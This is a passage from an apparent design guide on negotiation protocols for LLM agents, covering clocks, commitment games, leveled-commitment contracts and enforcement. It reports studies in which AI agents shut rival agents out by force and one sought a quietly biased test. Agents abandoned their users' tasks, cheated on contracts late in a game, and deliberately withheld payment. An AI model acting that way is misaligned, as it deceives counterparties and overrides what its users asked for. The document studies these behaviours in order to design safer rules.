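Speed is a separate problem from awareness of time. In the deadline study, GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of private reasoning before each message, and its negotiations ended after two or three messages. When Qwen3-8B knew only the initial time limit, it reached deals in 31.3% of negotiations with reasoning off and in none with reasoning on. An agent with a clock can still run over if it checks the clock too late. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to work for 75 seconds on one hard question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after fifteen.

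When two agents alternate on a shared clock, a slow agent leaves fewer turns for both. An agent can also stall on purpose. If the buyer's agent waits until three seconds remain and then offers 41, the seller's agent may have time to accept but not to bargain further, which makes the offer take-it-or-leave-it.

Equal time budgets prevent an agent from using up the other's time by stalling. Each agent gets, say, 30 seconds that run only during its own turns, as on a chess clock. But an agent that needs 2 seconds a turn can make 15 offers, while one that needs 10 seconds can make only three. If the rules let the slower agent only accept or refuse once its time runs out, the faster one can make its remaining offers without facing counteroffers. Owners who can afford faster models or hardware therefore gain an advantage unrelated to how well their agents bargain.

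Equal turn counts remove that advantage, since both agents get five offers however long they think. The faster agent has to wait for the slower one, and each reply still needs a time limit so that a crashed agent can't hold up the talks. A known number of turns also restores the advantage of making the last offer, so an operator may want to combine equal turn counts with an uncertain ending.

Some simulations measure time without using a real clock. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, counts each turn as 30 seconds of simulated time, however long the model takes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) measures time in tokens, which removes the effect of hardware differences but still penalises long reasoning.

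When agents negotiate over a bicycle, waiting another minute does the owners almost no harm, so equal turns with a generous limit on each reply are the better choice. Negotiations need a real clock when delay does damage. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gives the example of laboratory work, where a late answer can waste a sample. The protocol should then specify what happens when an agent misses its turn. One option is to leave the agent's last offer open until the deadline, so the other side can still accept it.

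## Deciding whether agents can commit or revise before a deal

Leaving an agent's last offer open protects the other side only if the agent can't withdraw it. A withdrawable offer lasts until the other side accepts it or the sender takes it back. A fixed offer stays open for a set time, such as an hour. An irrevocable offer binds its sender until the talks end.

Suppose the seller offers the bicycle at 70, and there is a 20% chance that a stranger will offer 85 within the hour. The seller can take the 85 if it can withdraw its own offer. If that offer is fixed for an hour and the buyer eventually accepts, the seller loses 15 when the stranger appears, or 3 on average. A fixed offer gives the buyer time to consult its owner or look at other bicycles. The tent-buying agent that waited for every supplier's final answer needed fixed offers, since otherwise the cheapest supplier could have withdrawn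 its offer before the slowest one replied. Withdrawable offers also need a rule for when an acceptance and a withdrawal cross. The simplest is to count whichever reaches the operator's server first.

An agent can help the other side by committing to keep an offer open, or hurt it by giving up its own right to make a better one. Giving up that right rules out further concessions, unlike the monotonic concession protocol, which stops an agent from taking back concessions it has already made. A designer has to decide whether to allow this second kind of commitment. A replanning rule then determines whether an agent may change its position after seeing the other's commitment.

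### A commitment game for the bicycle

Suppose both agents know that the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 100. Before they talk, each chooses whether to stay flexible or commit to a gain of 55, without seeing the other's choice. A gain of 55 means a price of 95 for the seller and 45 for the buyer. Two flexible agents settle at 70. A flexible agent that faces a committed one accepts the other's price, because a gain of 5 is better than nothing. The table gives the seller's gain first.

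| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer commits to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays flexible | 30, 30 | 5, 55 |
| Seller commits to 95 | 55, 5 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, so agents that can't tell their roles apart have to randomise. Let p be the probability that the other agent commits. Committing is worth 55(1 − p) and staying flexible is worth 5p + 30(1 − p). The two are equal when 25(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 5/6. Both agents commit, and the talks fail, in 25/36 of negotiations, or about 69%. Each agent expects 55/6, or about 9.2, less than a third of the 30 each would get if both stayed flexible.

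The damage depends on how large a gain an agent can commit to. If that gain is d instead of 55, the same calculation shows that each agent commits with probability p = (d − 30)/30. At a gain of 45, each agent commits half the time, a quarter of negotiations fail and each side expects 22.5. At 40, only one negotiation in nine fails and each side expects 26.7. An operator that allows commitments could therefore refuse commitments to prices far from recent ones for similar bicycles, though it can't calculate d without knowing both sides' limits.

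A chance to replan doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that after a clash each agent may drop its commitment once, again without seeing what the other does. The clash now leads to a second round of the same game, worth 9.2 to each agent instead of 0. Since 9.2 is more than the 5 from giving in, both agents always commit in the first round, and the talks still fail 69% of the time. A waiting period before commitments become binding has the same flaw if both agents decide simultaneously at the end of it.

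Revising in order works better. If a coin toss decides which agent must give its final answer first, that agent keeps its commitment and the other gives way. No sale fails and each agent's expected gain is 30, although the price is always 95 or 45. If the limits were private, some sales would still fail, because a buyer whose limit is 80 can't accept a price of 95.

### Schelling and Crawford on binding oneself

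The classic account of this tactic is *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) by the economist Thomas Schelling, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now leave the buyer worse off than no deal, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. For the bicycle, a buyer who wants to rule out every price above 45 would have to stake at least 55.

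The tactic works only if the seller can see the commitment and the buyer can't undo it. Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet, which reopens the bargaining and adds a third participant. When each side knows the other's limit and absolute commitments are freely available, the first firm offer wins. But if the parties bargain by letter, each may sign a commitment before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. A server could prevent such clashes by registering the first commitment it receives and rejecting the next, but that would give 55 to whichever agent had the faster connection.

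Schelling also noted that a negotiator can commit by sending an agent with instructions that are hard to change, provided the other side can see them. An owner can easily tell an LLM agent never to pay more than 45. But A2A agents are opaque to each other, so the seller can't verify the claim "I'm not authorised to go higher". A selling agent that calls 95 its final price isn't committed either, since the model chooses again at its next turn and may go lower. The offer becomes a commitment only when software blocks every lower price and the buyer can confirm that it does. Large traders can also commit through their reputation. A shop that sells thousands of bicycles can refuse a discount because every later customer would demand one, whereas a person selling one bicycle has no such reputation to protect. Keeping agreed prices private weakens this tactic, as Schelling observed of negotiations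 in general.

Vincent Crawford formalized these ideas in a 1982 model that explains why agents make incompatible demands even when they may be able to back down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) presents a close variant. Both agents announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each agent privately learns its cost of backing down, which is either zero or more than the whole surplus. Each then decides whether to stand firm. If both back down, they split the difference.

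Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of facing the high cost and so being stuck with its demand. If both demand 30 of the bicycle's surplus of 60, both get 30. But suppose the seller demands 36:

- The seller can back down 80% of the time. It then gets 33 if the buyer can also back down and 30 if the buyer is stuck, an average of 32.4.
- The seller is stuck 20% of the time. It then gets 36 unless the buyer is stuck too, an average of 28.8.

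Overall it expects about 31.7, so the even split isn't stable. The buyer has the same reason to ask for more. If both demand 36, the talks fail 4% of the time and each agent expects only 28.8. Dutta proves that whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium of this model has some risk of disagreement.

Changing what the agents know can remove that risk. In another version, both agents face the same cost of backing down, drawn from a range, and both learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to stand firm. The agents then never disagree in equilibrium, because the one with the higher demand ends up conceding, so neither wants to make the higher demand. A designer who allows commitments should therefore prefer a penalty for backing down that is visible to both sides and equal for both. Weak commitments also do less damage than strong ones. In *Bargaining with Weak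 Precommitments*, Tatur shows that as both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for unequal bargaining power.

### Commitment races

Crawford's agents make their demands at the same time, whereas Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that can choose when to bind themselves. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its next choice will give in to a commitment it already knows about, since 5 is better than 0. It will also exploit any other agent that reasons this way. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, and the longer it thinks, the more time the other has to commit first. This gives each agent a reason to commit early, even though all of them would do better if everyone learned more before committing.

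An agent that commits too hastily can lock itself into a bad position. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two advanced AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up in all-out war. For the bicycle with its price capped at 80, the Nash solution is a price of 70 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is 64. A seller that can't go below 70 and a buyer that can't go above 64 will make no deal and lose the whole surplus of 60, although each meant only to protect itself from unfair demands.

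One objection is that an agent clever enough to bind itself would foresee this outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early leads agents to do so before they are wise enough to foresee it. Another objection is that people rarely carry out threats that would ruin both sides. He replies that software can bind itself by changing its code, and that reputation may restrain a powerful AI less than it restrains a person. He says he holds these claims weakly.

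Both replies are weaker in an ordinary marketplace, where the operator decides whether agents can prove they have committed to a position. If they can't, an owner who gives an agent rigid instructions loses sales without pressuring anyone to concede. This protection is incomplete, because agents may learn from experience that some sellers never concede. According to Dutta, in later models where a few bargainers are known to be obstinate, ordinary bargainers imitate them, which can delay agreement.

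In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list mistaken commitments among the dangers of interacting AI systems. Their suggested directions include limiting the power to commit and keeping people involved in decisions. They also count a lack of credible commitment as a danger, because agents that can't make believable promises may miss deals that would benefit both sides. Banning all commitments would therefore be too broad.

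### Refusing to reward early commitments

An agent can try to end the race by making early commitments unprofitable. Suppose the buyer regards 70 as fair and the seller has committed to 95. The seller gains 55 if the buyer accepts, and neither gains anything if the buyer refuses. The buyer could accept with a probability slightly below 30/55, say 54%. The seller would then expect 29.7 from demanding 95, less than the 30 it could have had by asking for 70.

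This policy also limits the damage when the two sides disagree about what is fair. In the capped market, for example, the seller insists on 70 and the buyer may consider 64 fair. The seller would gain 24 at a price of 64 and 30 at a price of 70, so the buyer accepts 70 with a probability just under 24/30, or 80%. The agents lose about a fifth of such sales instead of all of them.

Once a seller has committed to 95, a buyer that follows the policy of refusing to reward early commitments expects only 2.7, compared with 5 from giving in. The buyer will then be tempted to drop the policy, so it deters sellers only if the buyer has already bound itself to it. The seller must also know about the policy before committing. If the seller commits first because it expects buyers to give in, the refusals come too late to change its demand. The buyer's commitment therefore has the same problem as the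 seller's, since its effect depends on which side learns of the other's commitment first.

The calculations also depend on both reservation prices. A buyer that guesses the seller's cost is 60 when it is 40 would think 80 was the fair price and accept demands it should often refuse. For low-value sales, a simpler remedy is for the operator to give agents no way to prove that an offer is final.

### Programs that read each other

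The buyer's refusal came too late because one agent had to commit without knowing the other's policy. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way for both to commit at once, with each commitment depending on the other. Each party hands over a computer program that will act for it, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither party could gain by submitting a different one. Here is a program that either agent could submit for the bicycle:

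```
if the other program's text is identical to this text:
    trade at 70
else:
    insist on a gain of 55
```

If both agents submit it, they trade at 70 and gain 30 each. If the seller submits anything else, the buyer's program will trade only at 55, and the seller gains at most 5. The same goes for the buyer, so neither has a reason to switch. With "trade at 70" replaced by "deliver" and the last line by "cheat", the program sustains cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. No change in the order of moves could do that.

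If programs cooperate only when their texts match exactly, one extra space can prevent a deal between two programs that would otherwise cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots can cooperate even if different programmers wrote them. But nobody can realistically prove how a large language model will bargain, because its choices depend on billions of learned numbers, its instructions and often chance. The paper instead uses language models as approximate interpreters that read a written policy and judge how to respond, which gives up the certainty of a proof.

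Letting agents read each other's code doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games with this rule. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

Program equilibrium also does not determine the price. Any price from 45 to 95 would work in the first branch of the bicycle program, because each agent would get at least the 5 it could secure by giving in. The programs can prevent a clash only after the agents have settled on one price.

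Each side has to verify that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that the other owner can't override the result. A marketplace could meet both conditions by running short settlement programs on its own server. An LLM agent would choose and submit a program, then be unable to intervene. The agents would have to trust the operator, but they wouldn't need to inspect each other's models.

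### Safe Pareto improvements

Even agents that can make binding joint agreements may not agree on a price. In the commitment game, the seller may expect the buyer to give in, while the buyer expects the seller to. Each then expects to gain 55, so no split of the 60 available satisfies both. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the game that leaves no party worse off, and at least one better off in some cases, however they would have played the original.

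In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) build such changes from tokens. The agents first bind themselves to a table that translates each pair of tokens into a real outcome. They then choose tokens instead of real moves. The table must make the outcomes better while keeping the structure of the original game, so that the agents have no reason to play differently.

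The improvement must come from some extra value. Suppose the ordinary talks cover only price, but a joint agreement could add delivery, which is again worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. The agents could then agree on the following table.

| Tokens chosen | Old gains (seller, buyer) | New gains (seller, buyer) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | 30, 30 | 35, 35 | Sale at 80 with delivery |
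| Only the seller commits | 55, 5 | 55, 15 | Sale at 100 with delivery |
| Only the buyer commits | 5, 55 | 15, 55 | Sale at 60 with delivery |
| Both commit | 0, 0 | 11, 11 | Sale at 80 with delivery in 31% of cases, otherwise no sale |

Every new gain is 0.8 times the old one plus 11. Stretching and shifting all of an agent's gains this way doesn't change which choice is better for it, so each agent should still commit with probability 5/6. They still clash 69% of the time, but a clash now gives each of them 11 on average. Each agent's expected gain rises from 9.2 to 18.3.

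Some failures have to stay in the table. If every clash led to a sale at 80, both agents would always commit and get 35 each. A seller that expected the buyer to give in would then get 35 instead of 55, so it wouldn't sign. The improvement is safe only because it doesn't depend on whose expectation is right.

Softening a clash in the wrong way can even make both sides worse off. Suppose each agent simply received 5 after a clash. Committing would then never leave an agent worse off than giving in, and would leave it better off whenever the other agent was flexible. Self-interested agents would therefore always commit and get 5 each, down from 9.2. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that first work out their usual demands and renegotiate only if these clash. Such a program delivers the promised gain only if its owner doesn't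 raise the initial demand because clashes now do less harm.

Without delivery, no table of this kind would help. Three of the four outcomes already share the full 60, so the agents can't raise one gain there without lowering the other. The same stretch and shift must apply to every outcome, so they can't improve the clash either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by letting the agents sell an outside party a contract tied to the tokens. For example, the agents could promise to trade at 70 after a clash and hand the buyer their combined gain of 60. An outsider who expects a clash 69% of the time would pay up to 41.7 in advance for that promise. If the agents split the payment, every outcome improves by 20.8 for each of them, and each expects 30. The outsider bears the risk that the agents take the money and then secretly agree not to clash.

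This approach assumes that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way, but LLM agents may not. In the cheap-talk experiment, changing the setting from business to teamwork altered how some small models behaved, even though the payoffs were identical. An operator should therefore test whether its agents choose tokens as they would choose real commitments.

What the agents have to verify depends on the version. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original proposal, owners instruct their agents to play as if the payoffs were different, so each owner needs proof of the other's instructions. Using tokens requires less proof. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) develops improvements from commitments that the parties can check after the fact. In the bicycle example, an operator that holds the buyer's payment can check which tokens the agents chose, run the 31% lottery and confirm delivery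 without knowing how either agent reasoned.

The idea can also help the designer compare protocols. This can be difficult when a protocol has several equilibria, because it is hard to predict which one agents will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests looking for cases where one protocol is a safe improvement on another, since the designer can then prefer it without predicting how agents will play.

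### Standstill rules

An agent can also commit by acting on the matter under negotiation before the talks end. If two agents are discussing how to change a shared database and one of them makes its change, the other must accept the result or do the work of reversing it. A standstill rule forbids such action during the talks. In the bicycle sale, it would stop the seller from handing the bicycle to someone else.

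Anthropic ran an experiment in 2026 that shows what can happen without such a rule. In each run, three copies of a Claude model worked on the same piece of software, each with instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and completed 120 runs per model. They counted a run as a truce if all the agents agreed on a resolution, as force if one agent imposed its outcome by shutting the others out, and as passivity if all but one refused to continue. The remaining runs never settled.

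With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The truce figure describes only how runs ended, and in some Mythos 5 runs one agent first won by force and then reversed it. The three agents were also copies of one model, so they may have understood one another more easily than agents from different companies would.

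A truce between agents may not be what their users want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the performance of their versions and adopt the winner's language, so the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them. In its reasoning, one agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour its own language. In other successful runs, the agents asked a person to step in. A standstill makes that easier, because the software stays unchanged while the agents wait for an answer.

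Anthropic didn't test a standstill rule, so the case for one is inferred from the situation the agents faced. No agent in the experiment could finish its task while the others were undoing it, and a pause would only have delayed each agent. But each would have needed to know that the others had paused too. The operator can provide that assurance by removing every agent's permission to change the disputed files until an agreement is recorded. Without that lock, the agents need a shared log that none of them can edit.

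Standstills favour whichever side is happy with things as they are. A buyer could open talks over the bicycle to keep it off the market while looking for a cheaper one, and the seller would lose any better offer that arrived in the meantime. A standstill should therefore expire after a set time, and the side that asks for an extension could pay for it. If the price is 3 an hour, which is what an open offer cost the seller, a buyer who needs another hour to consult its owner would probably pay, while one with no real interest in the bicycle would let the standstill end. A standstill on shared software also needs an exception for urgent repairs. The exception should cover only a list of repairs that the owners approve in advance, because otherwise each agent could call its own task urgent.

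## Deciding what happens when an agent abandons a deal

A standstill ends when the agents agree, but circumstances can still change before the bicycle changes hands. A stranger may offer the seller more, or the buyer may find a cheaper bicycle. An agent can also change its mind without any outside event, for example if it accepted on a rough estimate and a more careful calculation then shows that the deal was a poor one. The protocol therefore needs a rule for leaving a deal, and there are four basic choices:

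- **No exit.** The deal stands whatever happens.
- **Free exit.** Either agent may leave at no cost.
- **Exit at a price.** Either agent may leave by paying the other a decommitment penalty fixed in advance.
- **Renegotiation by consent.** The deal stands unless both agents agree to change or cancel it.

Suppose the agents have agreed on a price of 70, with handover on Friday, so each expects to gain 30. On Wednesday a newcomer who values the bicycle at 120 offers the seller 105. Selling to the newcomer would raise the total surplus from 60 to 80. If the penalty for leaving the first deal is 30, the seller leaves, because the newcomer is offering 35 more than the first buyer. After paying the penalty, the seller gains 35, and the newcomer gains 15. The first buyer receives the 30, the same amount it would have gained from the bicycle.

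Suppose the newcomer values the bicycle at only 95 and offers 90. The seller would earn an extra 20 by switching, which doesn't cover a penalty of 30, so it keeps the original deal. With a penalty of 10, the seller would profit from leaving, but the surplus would fall from 60 to 55.

| Rule | Surplus if the newcomer offers 105 | First buyer's gain | Surplus if the newcomer offers 90 | First buyer's gain |
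|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Free exit | 80 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Exit for 10 | 80 | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| Exit for 30 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Renegotiation by consent | 80 | 30 to 35 | 60 | 30 |

If the rules allow no exit, the first buyer could still take the bicycle and resell it to the newcomer, but only if the two find each other. Many services, such as catering for a particular wedding, can't be resold. Under renegotiation by consent, the seller can offer the first buyer between 30 and 35 to cancel the deal. That gives the same result as the penalty of 30, provided the seller and first buyer agree on a sum before the newcomer leaves.

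### Setting the penalty

The penalty of 30 works because it equals the gain the first buyer loses. The seller then leaves only for an offer above 100, and anyone willing to pay that much values the bicycle more than the first buyer does. The penalty can still prevent a useful exit if a newcomer values the bicycle at 120 but offers only 95, which is too little to cover the seller's penalty. The newcomer can fix this by offering more than 100.

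The right penalty depends on the price and on the injured party's alternatives. At a price of 80, the first buyer would lose only 20. If it could buy an equally good bicycle elsewhere for 80, losing this one at 70 would cost it only 10. The penalty for a buyer who leaves is set the same way. If the seller can resell for 60, it has lost 10, not 30.

A penalty set as a flat percentage of the price doesn't account for any of this. *New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (Aknine, 2014) gives an example in which a travel package costs $1,100 and the penalty is 10%. In the bicycle deal, a 10% penalty would be 7, so the seller would abandon the deal for an offer of 78 from someone who values the bicycle at 80, and the surplus would fall to 40.

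Setting the right penalty is harder when the buyer's loss is private, because the seller can't check a buyer's claim that losing the deal would cost it 30. Suppose the newcomer's offer is equally likely to lie anywhere between 70 and 130, and the penalty is whatever loss the buyer reports. If the buyer honestly reports 30, the seller leaves half the time and the buyer breaks even on each exit. If it reports 45, the seller leaves only a quarter of the time, but each exit pays the buyer 15 more than it lost, for an average gain of 3.75 per deal. The buyer therefore gains by exaggerating, and it gets the bicycle when the newcomer offers between 100 and 115, even though the newcomer values it more.

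The operator can remove this incentive by making the buyer pay the seller for protection when they sign. For each extra unit of penalty, the buyer pays a fee equal to the probability that the seller will leave at that penalty. Raising the penalty from 30 to 31 costs the buyer about 0.50, which is roughly the extra compensation it can expect. A higher penalty also makes an exit less likely, which hurts a buyer that has overstated its loss, because it profits from exits, and helps one that has understated it. The buyer therefore does best by reporting its true loss. To set the fee, the operator has to know how later offers are likely to be distributed, perhaps from records of similar sales.

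Private losses are still a problem when agents renegotiate. The first buyer may demand 40 to release the seller when the seller can afford only 35, because neither knows the other's figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers this second negotiation too, so under the theorem's conditions the agents will miss some worthwhile releases.

### Replanning around promises

The penalty also helps an agent decide how much weight to give a promise when it replans. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) distinguishes three approaches. An agent can start again as if it had no earlier plan, keep the new plan as close as possible to the old one, or try to keep the promises that other agents rely on. In the third approach, each promise is a goal that the agent may give up for a stated penalty, since changed circumstances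 may have made some promises impossible to keep.

These approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the seller has promised delivery on Friday and the courier cancels. The seller could book the same courier for Monday, which changes one detail of the plan but breaks the promise, or ride the bicycle to the buyer's house on Friday, which keeps the promise but changes most of the plan. In tests on a simulated warehouse, Talamadupula and colleagues found that optimising for one of these aims was a poor way to achieve another.

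If the seller planned from scratch when a newcomer arrived, it would sell to the highest bidder. If its agent counts breaking the promise as a cost of 30, it accepts an offer of 105 and refuses one of 90. An LLM agent can do this only if its input includes the outstanding promises and their penalties when it replans, so the operator should supply them from its own records.

### Leveled-commitment contracts

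The standard way to let agents leave a deal by paying a penalty comes from *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, by the computer scientists Sandholm and Lesser. A leveled-commitment contract states what each side must do, the price, and a penalty for each side. Either agent can leave without giving a reason if it pays its penalty to the other. The agents choose how binding the deal is by setting the penalties anywhere from zero, which allows free exit, to so high that exit is effectively impossible.

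The agents could instead list the events that would cancel the deal, such as an offer above 100. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give three reasons why such contingency contracts suit software agents badly. An owner may not know which events matter, or may find them too laborious to program. The number of combinations of events grows quickly as the list lengthens. And if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. A seller could invent a newcomer to escape a deal, whereas under a leveled-commitment contract it would still owe the 30.

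With a penalty on each side, an agent that wants to leave has a reason to wait, because the other may leave first and pay the penalty. In an example from Sandholm and Lesser, a client needs a job done, and a supplier has room for one job. The client's best outside quote is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the supplier's best outside offer anywhere from 0 to 110. If they wait for these outside offers, the client expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

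Suppose they sign at 52.5 instead, with a penalty of 30 for the client and 20 for the supplier. Each then learns its own outside offer, and the supplier must announce first whether it is leaving. The client will leave if its outside quote is below 22.5, which has a probability of 22.5%. A supplier that ignored this possibility would leave for any offer above 72.5, but a strategic supplier leaves only for an offer above about 87. If it stays and the client leaves, it can take its outside offer without paying its own penalty of 20, and it also collects the client's penalty of 30. A supplier with an outside offer of 80 therefore stays, even though leaving would bring it 60 after the penalty and staying would bring it only 52.5 if the client kept the deal.

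Despite this reluctance, the contract makes both sides better off. The client's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the supplier's expected earnings rise from 55 to about 61.7. More generally, Sandholm and Lesser prove that some leveled-commitment contract is better for both sides than any binding one, as long as outside offers are bounded and there is some chance of an offer good enough to make leaving worthwhile. But agents still sometimes keep a contract that would have been better broken.

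Their advice to market designers can be applied directly to LLM agents:

- The agents should set the penalties for each contract, since the marketplace doesn't know their prospects. They should bargain over the price first and then choose the penalties that produce the largest total gain at that price. If they fix the penalties first, some ways of dividing the gain will shrink it.
- If both agents may want to leave, they should announce their decisions in turn. The last one then has a simple choice. If the other has left, it should stay and collect the penalty. Otherwise, it should leave only if its outside offer beats the deal by more than its own penalty.
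- Penalties should rise over time, and an offer should lapse once either side has left the contract based on it. Otherwise agents can leave and sign again in an endless loop.

Rising penalties also fit the bicycle sale, because a buyer who loses the deal on Thursday night has less time to find another bicycle than one who loses it on Monday. Aknine proposes a simple version with three phases. Both agents can leave without penalty while they explore offers. Once the supplier makes a formal bid, it must pay to withdraw, but the customer has a set period (48 hours in the travel example) to cancel without charge. After the customer accepts, the supplier can confirm the deal or pay the penalty.

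Leveled commitment can also encourage overconfidence. An agent that overestimates its chance of a better offer may sign a deal because it expects to escape for a small penalty. Sandholm and Lesser show that when only one side's prospects are uncertain, one agent's wrong beliefs don't reduce the expected gain of the other agent if that agent's beliefs are accurate, and the mistaken agent bears the loss.

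### When one side can reopen the price

Requiring consent to renegotiate protects an agent only if the old terms still stand when it refuses new ones. If the buyer can leave freely, it could wait until Thursday night, when the seller has turned everyone else away, and then offer 45. The seller would have to accept or start again.

The danger is greater when one side has already spent money on the deal, which economists call the hold-up problem. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The machine is worth nothing to anyone else. Under one contract, the buyer sees whether the seller has adapted the machine, then either buys it at $15,000 or there is no sale. The buyer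 will pay $15,000 only for an adapted machine, so the seller adapts it and earns $7,000. Under the renegotiable version, the buyer may decline that price and make one other offer. Once the seller has spent the $8,000, it does better to accept $1,000 than to get nothing.

Sellers adapted the machine in all 288 games with the firm option and in none of the 288 with the renegotiable one. When people played the same game in an earlier laboratory experiment, the rates were 90.9% and 67.2%. A contract that people treat as partly binding may therefore give no protection when both parties are agents. The result hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit, the payoff formulas or the statement that the deal was a one-off.

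The right to make the final offer mattered as much as the wording of the contract. When Yao and colleagues gave that right to the seller, every seller adapted the machine even without a contract. The experiment allowed only one final offer and no conversation, so it may overstate the problem for agents that can argue or expect to meet again. A designer should still avoid a rule that lets one side decline the agreed price and then dictate a new one.

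### Agreements that nobody enforces

The agents described so far had to honour the contract or pay the penalty. The main earlier experiment on agents that can break their word used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously, and the rules don't bind them to what they agreed. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a DeepMind study, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave two negotiation protocols to agents trained to play without communication.

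Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of agents had only one contract available, a promise not to attack each other in the coming turn. It took effect if both proposed it. Under Propose-Choose, each agent could offer every other agent a contract that fixed both sides' exact moves. Each agent then chose one contract from those it had sent or received, and two agents had a deal only if they chose the same one. The agents simulated the next turn to find contracts with a high Nash product.

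When the software made contracts binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Propose-Choose contracts were also far more detailed, so this difference doesn't show that Propose-Choose is the better protocol in general.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The most effective agent picked its own best move, assuming that its partner would keep the deal. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. Two kinds of defence reduced this advantage. Some agents refused to deal again with any agent that had cheated them. Others, called sanctioning agents, also chose moves that hurt the cheat's chances of winning, even when this lowered their own. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than the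 cheats.

The harder test was an agent tuned to beat six sanctioning agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from cheating was large enough and the others were too weak to retaliate. It honoured 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose, yet won 1.7% and 1.0% more often than the sanctioning agents. In games where it cheated, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose, and it won more than half of those games.

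A record of 99.8% honesty is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep its most important promise. The arrangement wasn't fully stable either. Punishing cheats reduces an agent's own payoff, so it may do better by leaving punishment to others, and if enough agents do this, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Agents' sanctions are also weakest near the end of a relationship, whereas a penalty that the operator already holds works equally well throughout.

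Language models show a similar pattern at the end of a contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out 11-week catering contracts that nobody enforced. Each model dealt with a program that complied as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after it had received all the food. Its total payoff was about 6% higher than a compliant program's.

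The models broke contracts about as often when the contracts were easier to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. The prompts had told the models to maximise their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break the contract first, or information that the parties would deal with each other again, the rate fell to between 3% and 13%. But an owner who profits from breaches has little reason to include such an instruction, so in a market of strangers the rules have to make keeping a contract more profitable than breaking it.

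### Comparing the supports for cooperation

The broadest recent comparison of such rules is Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. It covers four games in which each player is tempted to act against the common interest:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game, in which three players can each contribute or free-ride
- a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them
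- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower one earns a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other

The researchers tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. Without any support, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The study then added four kinds of support.

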